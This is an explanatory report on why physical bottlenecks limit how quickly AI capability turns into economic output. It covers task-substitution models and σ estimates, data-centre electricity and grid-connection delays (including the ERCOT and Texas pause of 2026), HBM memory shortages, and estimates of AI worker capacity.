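# How physical bottlenecks and human work set the pace at which AI capability becomes real-world output

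## Why better AI does not bring proportionally more output

A bottleneck is the input or step that limits the total output of a process, so improving the others adds little. The idea has long been used in factory management and economics, and it is now central to arguments about how artificial intelligence (AI) will affect economic growth, because AI models are improving much faster than most other things production needs. A model can propose a drug molecule in minutes, but people still have to make it, test it in cells, animals and patients, and get it approved by a regulator.

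Economists divide production into tasks, the pieces of work that together make a product or service. Some tasks are mental work, such as reading, calculating, writing code or choosing what to try next. Others include pouring concrete, running a test, getting a permit and waiting for cells to grow. A better AI model speeds up the mental work directly, but it speeds up the other tasks only indirectly or not at all.

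Earlier growth in computing power did not raise productivity proportionally. Charles Jones (2026) notes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that people now have 100 million times more transistors on their desks than in the 1970s but are nowhere near 100 million times more productive. A computer inverts a matrix almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert. According to Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), US income per person has grown at about 2% a year for 150 years. Neither electrification nor the internet changed that rate for long, though growth might have slowed without them.

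### A project of 100 days

Suppose a project takes 60 days of thinking followed by 40 days of physical work. If AI makes the thinking 10 times faster, the project takes 46 days instead of 100, which is about 2.2 times as fast. Even if the thinking took no time, the physical work would still take 40 days, so speeding up the thinking alone can't make the project more than 2.5 times as fast.

If the work that takes up a fraction p of a project's time goes k times faster, the whole project goes 1/((1−p) + p/k) times faster. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law and use it to estimate how much extra processors will help. In a 100-day project with 60 days of thinking and 40 days of physical work, making the thinking ten times faster saves 54 days. Making it ten times faster again saves only a little over 5. Halving the physical work would have cut the original project from 100 days to 80, a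 20% reduction. After the first tenfold improvement, it cuts the project from 46 days to 26, a 43% reduction.

The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* describes an economy with two industries, one writing opinion pieces and the other constructing buildings. If writing becomes 100 times faster and construction does not change, the economy perhaps doubles, because people still need buildings and more opinion pieces cannot replace them. The economist William Baumol described this mechanism in the 1960s. Industries that technology fails to improve become relatively more expensive and take up a growing share of spending.

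The 40-day minimum holds only if the amount of physical work stays the same. Better AI might choose experiments so well that half as many are enough, which would shorten the project to 26 days. It might also generate more ideas than the laboratory can test, which would leave more experiments waiting. Much of the disagreement about AI and growth is about how much AI can reduce the time that physical work takes.

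### Output as a function of tasks

An economy has more room to adjust than a single project. Buyers switch between goods, and a firm that is short of one input can lean on another. Economists capture this with a CES function (for "constant elasticity of substitution"). The version in Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, comes down to this:

$$Y=\left(\sum_i \alpha_i\,Y_i^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

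Y is total output, Y_i is the amount of task i done, and α_i is a weight for how much that task matters. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one task can replace another. If one task becomes 1% cheaper relative to another, buyers use about σ% more of it relative to the other. At σ = 0, production needs tasks in fixed proportions, just as a car needs four wheels and gains nothing from a fifth.

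When σ is below 1, the exponent on each task is negative (about −2.3 at σ = 0.3). A task done in enormous quantity then contributes a term close to zero, and the scarce tasks dominate the sum. Total output therefore stays finite however much of one task is done. Economists use the term "weak links" for essential tasks whose scarcity limits total output. The idea goes back to Michael Kremer's 1993 "O-ring" model, named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. A draft by Jones and Tonetti mentions that an earlier paper by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones used the word "bottlenecks" for the same property.

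Suppose that AI makes some group of tasks infinitely productive. The term for that group falls to zero and drops out of the sum, which leaves output equal to the amount of the remaining work times a constant made of the weights. Nobody can observe the weights. In a competitive market, though, each group's share of total spending equals its share of the sum, and national accounts do record spending. Call the group's share of spending before the change s, its cost share. Substituting it for the weights gives

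$$\frac{Y_{\text{after}}}{Y_{\text{before}}}=\left(\frac{1}{1-s}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{1-\sigma}}$$

Jones and Tonetti apply this to software, which makes up about 2% of US gross domestic product (GDP), and to all the work that people could do remotely at a computer. Labour earns about two thirds of GDP, and they assume half of that is for cognitive work, so s is one third in the second case. The table gives the factor by which output rises. The column for a tenfold improvement uses the same CES function but shrinks the cognitive term instead of removing it.

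| σ | Software infinitely productive (s = 2%) | Cognitive work 10 times as productive (s = 1/3) | Cognitive work infinitely productive (s = 1/3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.009 | 1.19 | 1.19 |
| 0.5 | 1.02 | 1.43 | 1.50 |
| 0.75 | 1.06 | 1.80 | 3.38 |
| 1 | no limit | 2.15 | no limit |

At σ = 0.3, the paper's preferred value, free and unlimited software makes the country about 0.9% richer, and free and unlimited cognitive work makes it 19% richer. (The paper prints 1.18 for cognitive work, but the formula gives 1.19.) Nearly all of the gain from cognitive work has arrived by the time that work is ten times as productive, so a better model doing the same tasks adds almost nothing after that.

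These numbers are low partly because the formula holds the amount of all other work fixed. It assumes that the accountants and programmers whose work has become free do not move to other tasks. If they could all move into the remaining tasks and be as good at them as the people already there, the exponent would become 1/(1−σ), and the gain from cognitive work at σ = 0.3 would be 78% instead of 19%. The 100-day project is the extreme case of that second formula: at σ = 0, with 60% of the time freed, it gives 1/(1−0.6), or 2.5. An office worker can't become an electrician in a month, so the real gain is probably nearer the lower figure over a few years and somewhere between the two over a working lifetime.

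### What is known about σ

At σ = 1 the exponent σ/(1−σ) has no finite value, and output becomes a product of the tasks, each raised to the power of its cost share. Enough of one task can then make up for a shortage of any other, so infinite software would make output infinite, even though software is only 2% of the economy. When σ is below 1, a task's share of spending shrinks as the task gets cheaper, so each further improvement applies to a smaller part of the economy. At σ = 1 that share stays constant, and every tenfold improvement multiplies output by the same factor. The sudden jump at σ = 1 occurs only for infinite improvements; the numbers in the tenfold column rise smoothly from 1.19 to 2.15.

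There are hardly any direct estimates of σ between tasks, but economists have often estimated the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour. The estimates Jones and Tonetti cite are all below 1. A review by Gechert and colleagues argues for a mean of 0.3, Young finds 0.4 to 0.5, and Oberfield and Raval find 0.5 to 0.7. Jones and Tonetti treat these as upper bounds on σ. When machines get cheaper, firms use more of them in the tasks machines already do, and also start using them for tasks that workers used to do. Estimates of the capital–labour elasticity include both responses, while σ covers only the first.

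Their other evidence is computers' share of income. If σ were above 1, the collapse in the price of computing should have raised that share. In American private business, it rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% during the boom of the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0%. The long decline fits σ below 1. The earlier rise suggests that new uses for a cheap input can raise its share for at least some years, even if σ is below 1.

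So σ below 1 has decent support, but 0.3 is a choice, and the choice matters a good deal. At σ = 0.7, the top of the cited range, infinitely productive cognitive work would multiply output by 2.6. Conversable Economist reports from Jones's published article that replacing all cognitive labour, which the article treats as half of economic inputs, would raise GDP by 19%. This matches the figure in the table, but with a share of one half, the formula gives 19% only at σ = 0.2. At σ = 0.3, it gives 35%.

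Jones and Tonetti calculate what would have happened if machines had kept improving at their actual pace after 1950 but had taken over no new tasks. In that scenario, US private business loses at least 87% of its growth up to 2023 in total factor productivity, the part of output growth that more labour and capital do not explain. If that is right, nearly all the gain came from machines taking on more tasks. The calculation's main weakness is that it relies on ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to identify which tasks machines had taken over by which decade. If the true rate of automation was half the tool's estimate, their minimum estimate of how much faster machines improve than people falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1, and the calculation proves very little. They label the paper preliminary.

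Some critics accept the model's algebra but doubt that the past is a guide to its inputs. Dominic Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, points out that ideas in the model improve all tasks generically, whereas real firms have a strong incentive to aim research at whichever task is holding them up. He adds that in the model either a machine or a person performs each task, but people often use AI to help them do a task, so better AI could raise human productivity on the scarce tasks.

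### What the limits are made of

The formula treats everything outside the improved tasks as one block. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, tried to identify what that block contains. He imagined a system smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields, running in millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. Economists call what one more unit of labour or capital adds its marginal return. An air force that has run out of planes, for example, gains little from more pilots. Amodei proposed asking about the marginal return to intelligence in the same way.

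The first of the five entries on his list is the speed of the outside world. Cells and animals grow at their own pace, hardware takes time to build, and experiments often have to run in sequence because each depends on the last. Such delays account for the project's 40 days, and they also apply to power stations and chip factories. The second entry is the need for data. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them, and greater intelligence would help little except by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner.

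His third entry, intrinsic complexity, works differently because it limits what thinking itself can achieve. In a chaotic system, such as three bodies orbiting one another, even a far better mind could predict only slightly further ahead than today's computers. The fourth is human constraints, such as laws, clinical trial rules, habits and the behaviour of governments. Nuclear power and supersonic flight both work, but regulation or public fear has limited their use. The last is physical laws. Nothing can travel faster than light, and a chip can hold only so many transistors per square centimetre before they become unreliable.

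Amodei calls his list of limiting factors a guess and gives no numbers. His most useful point may be that limits which are hard in the short run can soften later. For example, researchers might learn from cells in a dish what they now learn from live animals, or a government might simplify its clinical trials. He expects the factors to hold AI back heavily at first, and AI then to find more and more ways around all of them except physical laws. A commenter in the forum thread *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace* thought even this too cautious, and asked how anyone could be confident that most of these bottlenecks have no way around them, given many times more intellectual labour than civilisation has ever spent on any topic. Nobody can be confident of that, but finding a way around a bottleneck also takes time, some of it spent on building and testing.

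### People as a limit and as a help

In Jones and Tonetti's model, human work is the weak link because people get better at a given task much more slowly than machines do. Their examples of work that people will probably keep doing for decades include calming an elderly patient with dementia through a confused night and rewiring a renovated building. Whether this need for people is good or bad for output depends on the comparison, and the word "complement" has several distinct meanings.

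Augmentation means that a person working with AI does better than the person alone. Synergy also requires the pair to do better than the AI alone. If a doctor is right in 70% of cases, an AI system in 80%, and the two together in 75%, there is augmentation without synergy, and the patient would be better off with the AI alone. If the two together were right in 85% of cases, there would be synergy. In controlled experiments, human-AI pairs have on average not achieved synergy.

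AI complements human work, in the economic sense, when it makes an hour of that work more valuable. This usually happens because people do different tasks from the AI, so they don't need to outperform it at the tasks it does. In the 100-day project, saving one day of physical work shortened the project by 1% before AI and shortens it by 2.2% afterwards. The people who do that work have become more valuable to the project, though their skills have not changed. Benjamin Jones (2026), in *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs*, argues on such grounds that automation could benefit workers. That outcome is not guaranteed. In slides for a talk, Charles Jones notes that automating 75% of the tasks in a job can raise its wage, while automating all of them lowers it.

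If a job consists of ten essential tasks that take an hour each, a worker finishes one unit in ten hours. Suppose AI learns to do eight of the tasks at almost no cost. A firm without workers would still produce nothing, because two essential tasks would be left undone. A firm that moves its workers to those two tasks gets a unit from each worker every two hours, five times the old output, well before the job is fully automated. If the workers must also spend a quarter of an hour checking each of the AI's eight tasks, a unit takes four hours and output is two and a half times the old level. In both cases, the need for human work delays full automation, but human work also makes it possible to produce output with AI that can't do the whole job.

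The gains in this example come late. Automating the first five tasks only doubles output. Going from eight automated tasks to nine also doubles it, and automating the tenth removes the limit set by human hours. In real jobs, the list of tasks also changes. *The Last Ten Per Cent*, from the Economic Innovation Group, a research organisation, warns against treating a job as a checklist and crossing out the tasks that AI can do, since the remaining tasks may expand and new ones may appear.

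The same pattern holds for a whole economy. Jones and Tonetti consider an economy where machines become infinitely productive at 95% of tasks but can never do the other 5%. Output rises by a factor of 20^(σ/(1−σ)), about 3.6 at σ = 0.3. After that, growth slows to the rate at which people get better at the remaining tasks. Their sharpest critics disagree with them about how long machines will be unable to do those tasks. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) predicts that by about 2030 AI will exceed human productivity at whichever of them growth needs, largely because general-purpose robots will have arrived. Bayesian Investor therefore puts little weight on σ, since its value would matter much less once human labour is no longer the weak link. Some weak links would remain even then, in this view, but they would be more like limits on energy.

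## Electricity for American data centres

AI models run on chips in data centres, which draw electricity day and night. The Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimates that American data centres of all kinds used 176 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2023, or 4.4% of the country's electricity. *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites this estimate. The laboratory now projects a share of nearly 12% for 2030, as Osmonbekov reports in *AI wants electricity now. The electric grid needs years to catch up* (2026).

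AI accounts for most of the near-term growth. *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a report by the power industry's research institute, EPRI, and the research group Epoch AI, puts American AI data centres at about 5 gigawatts (GW) in August 2025 and possibly more than 50 GW by 2030. One gigawatt supplies about 750,000 homes. Chips cannot run without electricity, so the elasticity of substitution between the two is close to zero. Electricity therefore limits AI less if spending can increase the supply quickly.

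### From an empty site to a working data centre

Developers typically aim to open a data centre within 18 months, according to the trade publication Techstrong IT. Most of what the building needs from outside takes longer.

The developer first applies to the grid operator or the local utility. Engineers simulate the grid at its busiest hour with the new site added to find which lines and substations would overload. Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can't plug in* (2026) describes what follows. The operator quotes a price for the upgrades. If the developer goes ahead, the operator plans the physical connection and quotes a second price. The utility starts on the upgrades only after both sides have signed an agreement. For agreements signed in 2023, the median time from application to signature was 34 months. An applicant who drops out can also invalidate other applicants' studies,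 which assumed upgrades that nobody will now build. In one extreme case, a new study raised a wind farm's upgrade bill from $33.5 million to $99 million after the farm had started operating.

Power plants wait in a separate but similar queue. Berkeley Lab research that Osmonbekov cites found that plants that opened in 2025 took a median of five years from application to operation. This delays data centres too, since a region without spare capacity has to add plants before it can serve them. Data centres' own waits vary by place. In early 2025, CSIS put the wait in Northern Virginia, the world's largest data centre market, at up to seven years.

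A site also needs transformers, which lower the high voltage of transmission lines to a level the building can use. Techstrong IT reports that delivery of a large transformer took 24 to 30 months before 2020 and can now take five years. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie puts delivery times for critical electrical components in general at 18 to 36 months, according to a summary by the American Public Power Association.

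For new generation, most developers turn to gas. A gas plant can take as little as a year to build, but by early 2025 GE, Mitsubishi and Siemens had turbine orders stretching past 2028. CSIS therefore expected a plant ordered at that time to start in 2030 or later. Solar farms are faster to build, and the country added a record 30 GW of them in 2024. However, planners at PJM, the largest American grid operator, count on only 13% of a solar farm's rated output when demand peaks, which would make the 30 GW worth about 4 GW of dependable supply. American developers built much faster between 2001 and 2005, when they added over 220 GW, so the present pace isn't a physical maximum. But turbine makers would have to expand before developers could build that fast again.

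*The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles* (Martucci, 2026) lists skilled labour among the shortages that threaten even projects backed by big technology companies. A finished campus may need few workers. *Texas’ First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX’s $24B Starbase* (Kern, 2026) cites a Texas Tribune figure of about 100 for the Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, part of a project led by OpenAI and SoftBank, although it also reports that Oracle's representatives speak of 1,000 long-term jobs.

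| Step | Time | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| Building and opening the data centre | 18 months | Developers' usual target |
| Grid studies and agreement | 34 months | Median for agreements signed in 2023 |
| Connecting a power plant | 5 years | Median for plants opened in 2025, application to operation |
| Connecting a data centre | Up to 7 years | Northern Virginia, early 2025 |
| Critical electrical components | 18–36 months | Wood Mackenzie |
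| Large transformer | Up to 5 years | Slowest deliveries |
| New gas plant | About 5 years or more | Ordered in early 2025 |

These waits overlap, because a developer can order transformers while engineers are still studying the grid. The opening date depends on the slowest step, which is rarely constructing the building. A developer who put up the building in six months instead of 18 would usually just wait longer for power.

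### Texas and its queue of 474 GW

Developers like Texas because land is plentiful, permits are easy to get and new power plants connect quickly. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) runs the grid that supplies 90% of the state's electricity. In October 2025, requests to connect data centres to this grid totalled 143.5 GW. By August 2026, requests from all large users had reached 474 GW, about 90% of it for data centres, according to Foley & Lardner's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections And Calls For Verification* (2026). The 474 GW total is more than five times the highest demand the grid has ever met.

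Much of the queue is speculative. A developer may apply at several sites for one project, or apply before finding a customer. Thomas Gleeson, chair of the state's utility regulator, said in June that "a lot of that load will not actually come here", as Kern reports.

A new procedure gives a rough idea of how much. In June, regulators let ERCOT study projects of 75 megawatts (MW) or more together instead of one by one, according to Texas Energy Report's *PUC Approves ERCOT’s Batch Zero Process for Connecting Large Electricity Users* (2026). To enter the first group, called Batch Zero, most developers had to put up security of $50,000 per MW by 24 July, according to Mondaq's *Recent Developments In Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026). That is $50 million for a 1 GW site. KERA News' *ERCOT to survey more than 400 data centers* (2026) gives a preliminary count of 362 projects inside the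 group, asking for 191.8 GW, and 373 outside it, asking for more than 300 GW.

About 60% of the requested power did not qualify. Some of the excluded projects may be real but not ready, and applications for the next group should open in summer 2027. But the 191.8 GW that did qualify is still about twice the grid's record demand, so a good deal of it is probably still speculative.

On 3 August 2026, Governor Greg Abbott of Texas ordered an audit of the data centres waiting to connect to the grid and stopped further connections until it was complete. ERCOT's *Batch Zero Verification and Audit PUCT Presentation* (2026) reports that ERCOT, the state's grid operator, stopped giving final approval to switch on data centres and cryptocurrency sites of 75 MW or more. Seventeen sites needed only that approval. Their demand would reach 6.6 GW within five years, more than a quarter of the roughly 24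 GW that Wood Mackenzie gives for all American data centres in 2026.

The pause did not cover sites below 75 MW. According to Houston Public Media's *ERCOT says it plans to complete governor's data center audit by December* (2026), it also did not cover sites under construction that already had approval to connect, sites that generate their own power without a grid connection, or the parts of Texas outside ERCOT's grid.

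ERCOT's presentation also shows how much of the wait is office work. Developers must submit a technical model of how their site will behave on the grid. ERCOT had reviewed 290 of these models and found about 18% acceptable at first review. It could not finish the rest by its August deadline, partly because developers submitted data in such different ways. AI could plausibly speed up this work, though it would do little to speed up the delivery of transformers.

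In September, Abbott extended the pause to environmental permits. State regulators resumed reviewing them in mid-November, according to *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*, a Texas Tribune article reprinted by La Nación. The first permit appears to have gone to SpaceX for a $24 billion project, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause*. By then Abbott had lost the November election to Gina Hinojosa, who promised to keep projects paused until legislators pass stricter laws.

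As of 3 December, 95% of the projects in the audit had answered ERCOT's questions, according to KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026). ERCOT plans to finish the audit by 10 December and present it to the regulator on 17 December. ERCOT's own pause on large sites lasts until it has verified the Batch Zero projects. Hinojosa takes office in January, so a second pause could follow soon after the first. The joint grid study comes after the verification. ERCOT's deadline for the study's results was 9 April 2027, but it warned in August that it might need longer.

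### Capacity that arrives late or never

Goldman Sachs recently predicted that only 50–60% of planned data centre capacity will come online, Martucci reports. The Week's *Data centers* gives the bank's estimate as 50% and limits it to the near term, so some of the remaining capacity might come online later. Kathryn Burke of the insurance firm Marsh told Osmonbekov that 50–60% of projects will miss the one-to-two-year schedule companies hope for. Her figure is one practitioner's judgement and refers to late projects rather than capacity that comes online.

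How much a 50% shortfall matters depends on how realistic the plans were. Developers have withdrawn 72% of the grid connection requests they submitted since 2000, according to Works in Progress, and in Texas the plans include duplicates. If half of an inflated total never appears, AI companies may still get most of what they need.

However, some of the losses are real projects. After regulators in New Mexico blocked a gas pipeline for Oracle's Project Jupiter, the company issued a notice under force majeure, the contract clause for events outside a company's control, to protect itself from the cost of delay or cancellation. Oracle's campus in Abilene had six of its eight buildings by September, which Epoch AI converts to 618 MW. Kern observes that the Texan projects being built tend to have a customer and their own source of power.

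### Why leaving the grid does not escape the shortage

A developer facing a five-year wait for a grid connection can try to generate its own power. When xAI opened its data centre in Memphis in 2024, it could reportedly draw only 8 MW from the grid, so it installed 422 MW of gas turbines on the site. Works in Progress reports that 62% of data centres are considering something similar.

*Supply Chain, Energy, and AI Nexus* (2026), by the American research institute RAND, examines whether there is enough equipment for either route. RAND listed 220 components, 113 for the grid and its power plants and 107 for the data centre's own site, and scored their supply chains on factors such as how few suppliers there are, how much trade volumes swing and whether imports are falling. Equipment for generating power generally scored as more vulnerable than equipment for transmitting it. Steam and gas turbines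 are among the most vulnerable components for generation, as are large transformers and circuit breakers for transmission.

A developer who generates power off the grid avoids the connection queue, and perhaps some permits and transmission limits, but still needs turbines or other generating equipment, which utilities are also ordering. In the short run, a turbine that goes to a data centre in Memphis is one that a power company elsewhere can't have, so the developer gets power sooner without adding much to the national supply.

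In RAND's scenarios, further disruption to key generating components leaves the country with 7% to 31% less available generating capacity in 2030 than it would have with no additional delays. For on-site systems, disruption to battery components reduces capacity by about 8%. These scenarios are illustrative and can't be used to judge how likely a 31% loss is. RAND's vulnerability scores are rough in places because they depend on customs categories. Geothermal wells, for example, rank among the most vulnerable items, but the category used for them covers whole drilling and production platforms.

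### The argument that power is too cheap to matter

The opposing argument is that electricity is a small part of a data centre's cost, so owners can afford to pay whatever it takes to get it. A site that draws 1 GW all year uses 8.76 million megawatt-hours (MWh), which would cost about $530 million at an assumed price of $60 per MWh.

The 1.2 GW Abilene campus will cost well over $40 billion, or at least $33 billion per gigawatt. Chips lose value quickly. If the owner writes off the whole sum over five years, chips and buildings cost about $6.7 billion per gigawatt each year, excluding interest and staff. The table shows the effect of higher power prices.

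| Price per MWh | Yearly power bill | Share of yearly cost | Rise in total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| $60 | $0.53 billion | 7% | – |
| $120 | $1.05 billion | 14% | 7% |
| $160 (average household rate) | $1.40 billion | 17% | 12% |
| $300 | $2.63 billion | 28% | 29% |

Doubling the price of electricity makes the computing about 7% more expensive, but leaving a finished site idle costs far more. In a year, its installed chips lose $6.7 billion in value, enough to pay for nearly 13 years of electricity at $60 per megawatt-hour. Even if the site cost only $20 billion per gigawatt to build, electricity would be only 12% of the yearly cost.

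Owners' behaviour is consistent with this arithmetic. The portable generators that xAI rented in Memphis cost far more per unit of electricity than a large power station, and CSIS finds that developers care much more about how soon they get electricity than about its price. Their spending also adds supply that would otherwise not exist. Utilities are keeping old coal plants open, Microsoft's contract is paying for the restart of a reactor at Three Mile Island, and some developers are refurbishing used equipment.

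Because electricity is a small share of a data centre's costs, its owner can tolerate high prices, but the chips still need enough power to run. If a site receives 10% less power than its chips need, roughly 10% of the computing stops. Until turbine makers expand their factories, a buyer who pays more can get turbines sooner, but mostly by delaying deliveries to other buyers.

### Using the grid's idle hours

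The stronger version of the argument is that data centres could be powered without many new turbines. Grid operators build for a few peak hours a year, and much of the equipment is idle the rest of the time. In 2024, 42% of ERCOT's capacity went unused for half the time. A data centre that cuts its consumption in the peak hours could use that idle capacity without adding to the peak.

In 2025, researchers at Duke University estimated that the existing American system could take on about 100 GW of new demand on this basis without new power plants or lines, according to CFR's *America May Not Need a Massive Energy Build-Out*. In return, the data centres would give up 0.5% of their yearly electricity. A 1 GW site would run at three-quarters power for about 175 hours a year, which is equivalent to losing 44 hours at full power. At the costs worked out above, the owner would lose the use of about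 $33 million worth of chips and buildings a year. That loss is tiny compared with the value of connecting even a few months earlier. Batteries or on-site generators could supply the missing power, or software could move computing to another hour or another site.

Varun Sivaram, who wrote the summary, runs a company that sells such software. CSIS, however, finds that the country has effectively no spare capacity and must match each new gigawatt of data centres with a new gigawatt of supply. The two assessments conflict less than they seem to, because CSIS counts capacity at the peak and the Duke researchers count what is free at other times. CSIS is right if data centre operators insist on full power in every hour.

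The estimate of 100 GW is also a national total, but each site depends on the lines and substations near it. A flexible data centre still needs its own transformers, and engineers still have to study its connection to the grid. Flexibility mainly shortens the wait for new power plants and large transmission upgrades.

Grid operators are beginning to offer interruptible service. Batch Zero has a route for users who let ERCOT cut their supply when local lines are full. In November 2026, PJM asked federal regulators to approve interruptible service for large users and a 12-month joint study of new data centres and power plants, according to The Vanguard USA's *PJM Files Fast Energization Plan for Large Loads at FERC*. PJM expects to take the first applications for the joint study in late November 2027, so the study will do little for anyone who wants to open before 2029.

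### Amount, price or timing

The evidence suggests that a power shortfall would mainly delay AI capacity. On EPRI's path, that capacity grows from 5 GW in 2025 to 50 GW in 2030, doubling about every 18 months. If half of the additional 45 GW were missing in 2030, as in Goldman's lower figure, the country would have 27.5 GW, which it would have reached about 16 months earlier on EPRI's path. The delay would remain about 16 months if construction continued at the same relative pace afterwards.

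A lasting shortage would also limit the amount of computing, though less than the electricity supply alone suggests. EPRI assumes that chips will do 33–52% more computing per unit of energy each year. Owners could therefore increase their computing by about a third to a half each year by replacing old chips, even with no new power. But the computing used in the largest training runs has grown 4.2-fold a year since 2018, so a long freeze on new power would severely slow that growth without ending it.

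Higher electricity prices have little effect on the price of AI, since even doubling them adds only about 7% to the cost of computing. They affect other customers more. PJM's yearly auction, in which electricity suppliers pay to ensure that enough capacity is available, cost $2.2 billion in 2024 and $14.7 billion in 2025. Works in Progress attributes much of the increase to the slow queue for new plants, and data centres account for most of the growth in demand that PJM forecasts. Texans' objections to new data centres include higher energy bills, noise and water use.

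This weakens the argument that owners can simply pay. When they pay high prices, they can raise the bills of other people, who vote for the officials who grant permits and connections. The 17 sites in Texas had finished every other step in ERCOT's process, and their owners could not have switched them on during the pause by paying more for electricity.

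## Chips, memory and the speed of AI research

A data centre with power still needs AI chips, and manufacturers can build those only as fast as the scarcest part arrives. Production starts with a wafer, a thin disc of silicon. Lithography machines use light to print circuits on it, layer by layer. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest patterns, and the Taiwanese company TSMC uses them to make most of the advanced AI processors. Other companies make DRAM, the working memory of nearly every computer. For AI, they stack DRAM chips into high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which passes data to a processor much faster than ordinary memory. In the last step, packaging, a factory mounts the processor and several HBM stacks on a shared base to make the finished part, called an accelerator.

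### The memory shortage

Memory appears to be the scarcest of these parts in late 2026. The South Korean memory maker SK hynix (2026) expects demand to exceed supply through 2030, because the most advanced production processes are difficult and new plants take a long time to build. The company holds nearly half of the HBM market, according to data from the bank Nomura cited in Mediafax's *Cererea pentru cipurile AI este de două ori mai mare decât oferta* (2026).

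In October, SK hynix managers told analysts that customers wanted more than twice as much as the company could supply, according to 董 (2026), *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会*. Some customers are switching from 12-layer HBM stacks to eight-layer ones. A manufacturer can make two 12-layer stacks or three eight-layer stacks from 24 DRAM chips, so the same memory goes into more accelerators. Customers would gain little from this if packaging were scarcer than memory, since every extra stack needs packaging too. High memory prices could also be part of the reason for the switch.

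SK hynix has the money to expand. *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says* (Ganglani, 2026) reports that the company's operating profit in the third quarter of 2026 was 83.3 trillion won ($62 billion). It plans to spend at least 40 trillion won on capacity in 2026, up from about 30 trillion in 2025. But a new factory takes years to build and then more time to reach full output. One $13 billion plant should start operating only in 2030, according to *Nedostatek pamětí může trvat až do roku 2030, říká výrobce SK Hynix* (Root.cz, 2026).

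Some capacity will arrive earlier. According to 杨 (2026), in *SK海力士 2026 财年前三季度报归母净利润 173.68 万亿韩元*, SK hynix wants its M15X plant to reach full capacity by the end of 2026, and part of its 2027 budget is for starting up its first factory in Yongin. Managers warned that new factories add less supply than they used to, because HBM takes more production resources and finer circuits no longer add as much memory per wafer. They expect achievable demand for DRAM to grow by around 25% in 2027, while the big cloud companies' capital spending grows by more than 60%.

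Forecasts of the shortage's end have moved later. Chipmakers had previously expected it to last until 2028, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *SK hynix says DRAM, HBM booked through 2029 as profit soars* (2026). Samsung had earlier warned that it would last until at least 2027, according to Denar.mk's *Лоши вести за купувачите, недостигот на RAM меморија може да трае* (2026). Samsung's date is a minimum, so it doesn't contradict the later ones.

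The main disagreement comes from investors. Even after a strong rise in late October, SK hynix shares were just over 50% below their mid-year peak because investors feared that AI spending would slow. Ganglani also reports the Bank of Korea's warning that the country's exports could fall up to $100 billion short of earlier forecasts if big American technology companies cut their infrastructure spending. TechRadar's *RAM 'demand exceeding supply to persist through 2030' warns SK Hynix* (2026) points out that memory makers gain from predicting a long shortage.

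The company's claim that its DRAM and HBM are "effectively sold out" through 2029 mixes signed contracts with negotiations. Long-term agreements with 14 customers, who pay deposits, cover more than half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028. The rest is demand still under discussion. Buyers who fear a shortage have a reason to ask for more than they need, as developers did in Texas, so stated demand of twice the supply doesn't prove that buyers will lack half the memory they need. The contracts make a severe shortage in 2027 and 2028 fairly credible. The forecast for 2030 depends much more on whether AI companies keep spending.

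### How many AI workers the chips can run

Inference compute, the capacity used to run trained models, limits how many AI workers can operate at once. An AI worker here means a model doing as much in a day as one person would, on tasks it can do at all. Models read and write text in tokens, pieces of about three quarters of a word. The number of AI workers is then

$$N=\frac{\text{tokens the installed chips can produce per day}}{\text{tokens one worker-day of work uses}}$$

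A campus that draws 1 GW, a little less than the planned size of the Abilene site, can power 500,000 accelerators if each needs 2 kW, including its share of cooling and networking. If each accelerator generates an average of 1,000 tokens a second, the campus produces about 43 trillion tokens a day. The power and speed figures are round assumptions, and real speeds vary widely with the size of the model.

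Memory affects this speed directly. Before an accelerator writes the next token, it has to read the relevant parts of the model from memory. If it can read 8 terabytes a second and each step requires reading 100 gigabytes, it can take at most 80 steps a second. One step can add a token to several tasks at once, so with 12 tasks in progress the accelerator can write up to 960 tokens a second. Each task also needs memory for its own text so far. An accelerator with shorter HBM stacks therefore has room for fewer tasks, unless each DRAM chip holds more. Customers who accept eight-layer stacks get more accelerators, but the number of AI workers they can run may rise by much less.

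The biggest unknown is how many tokens a day's work uses. A person who thought in words at 200 a minute for eight hours would use about 130,000 tokens. An AI agent that reasons at length, tries several approaches and checks the results might use a hundred times as many. The last column of the table assumes the same chips do 2.5 times as much work after a year of software improvements.

| Tokens per worker-day | AI workers per gigawatt | After one year of efficiency gains |
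|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 430 million | 1.1 billion |
| 1 million | 43 million | 110 million |
| 10 million | 4.3 million | 11 million |

The United States has roughly 160 million human workers, so even the number in the lowest row is large for one campus. However, AI companies also need their chips to train models, run experiments and answer ordinary users. Failed attempts also use tokens, so if half of an agent's attempts fail, each finished day of work takes twice as many tokens.

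*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) derives the 2.5-fold gain from four estimates of how fast the computing needed for a fixed level of performance is falling. The most relevant estimate uses the prices of openly available models that reach a given score on graduate-level science questions. After removing the effect of better hardware, it implies that the same chips can do about 3.2 times as much of this work each year. The other three estimates use the cost of training models. The plausible range for the combined figure is 1.5 to 7.5.

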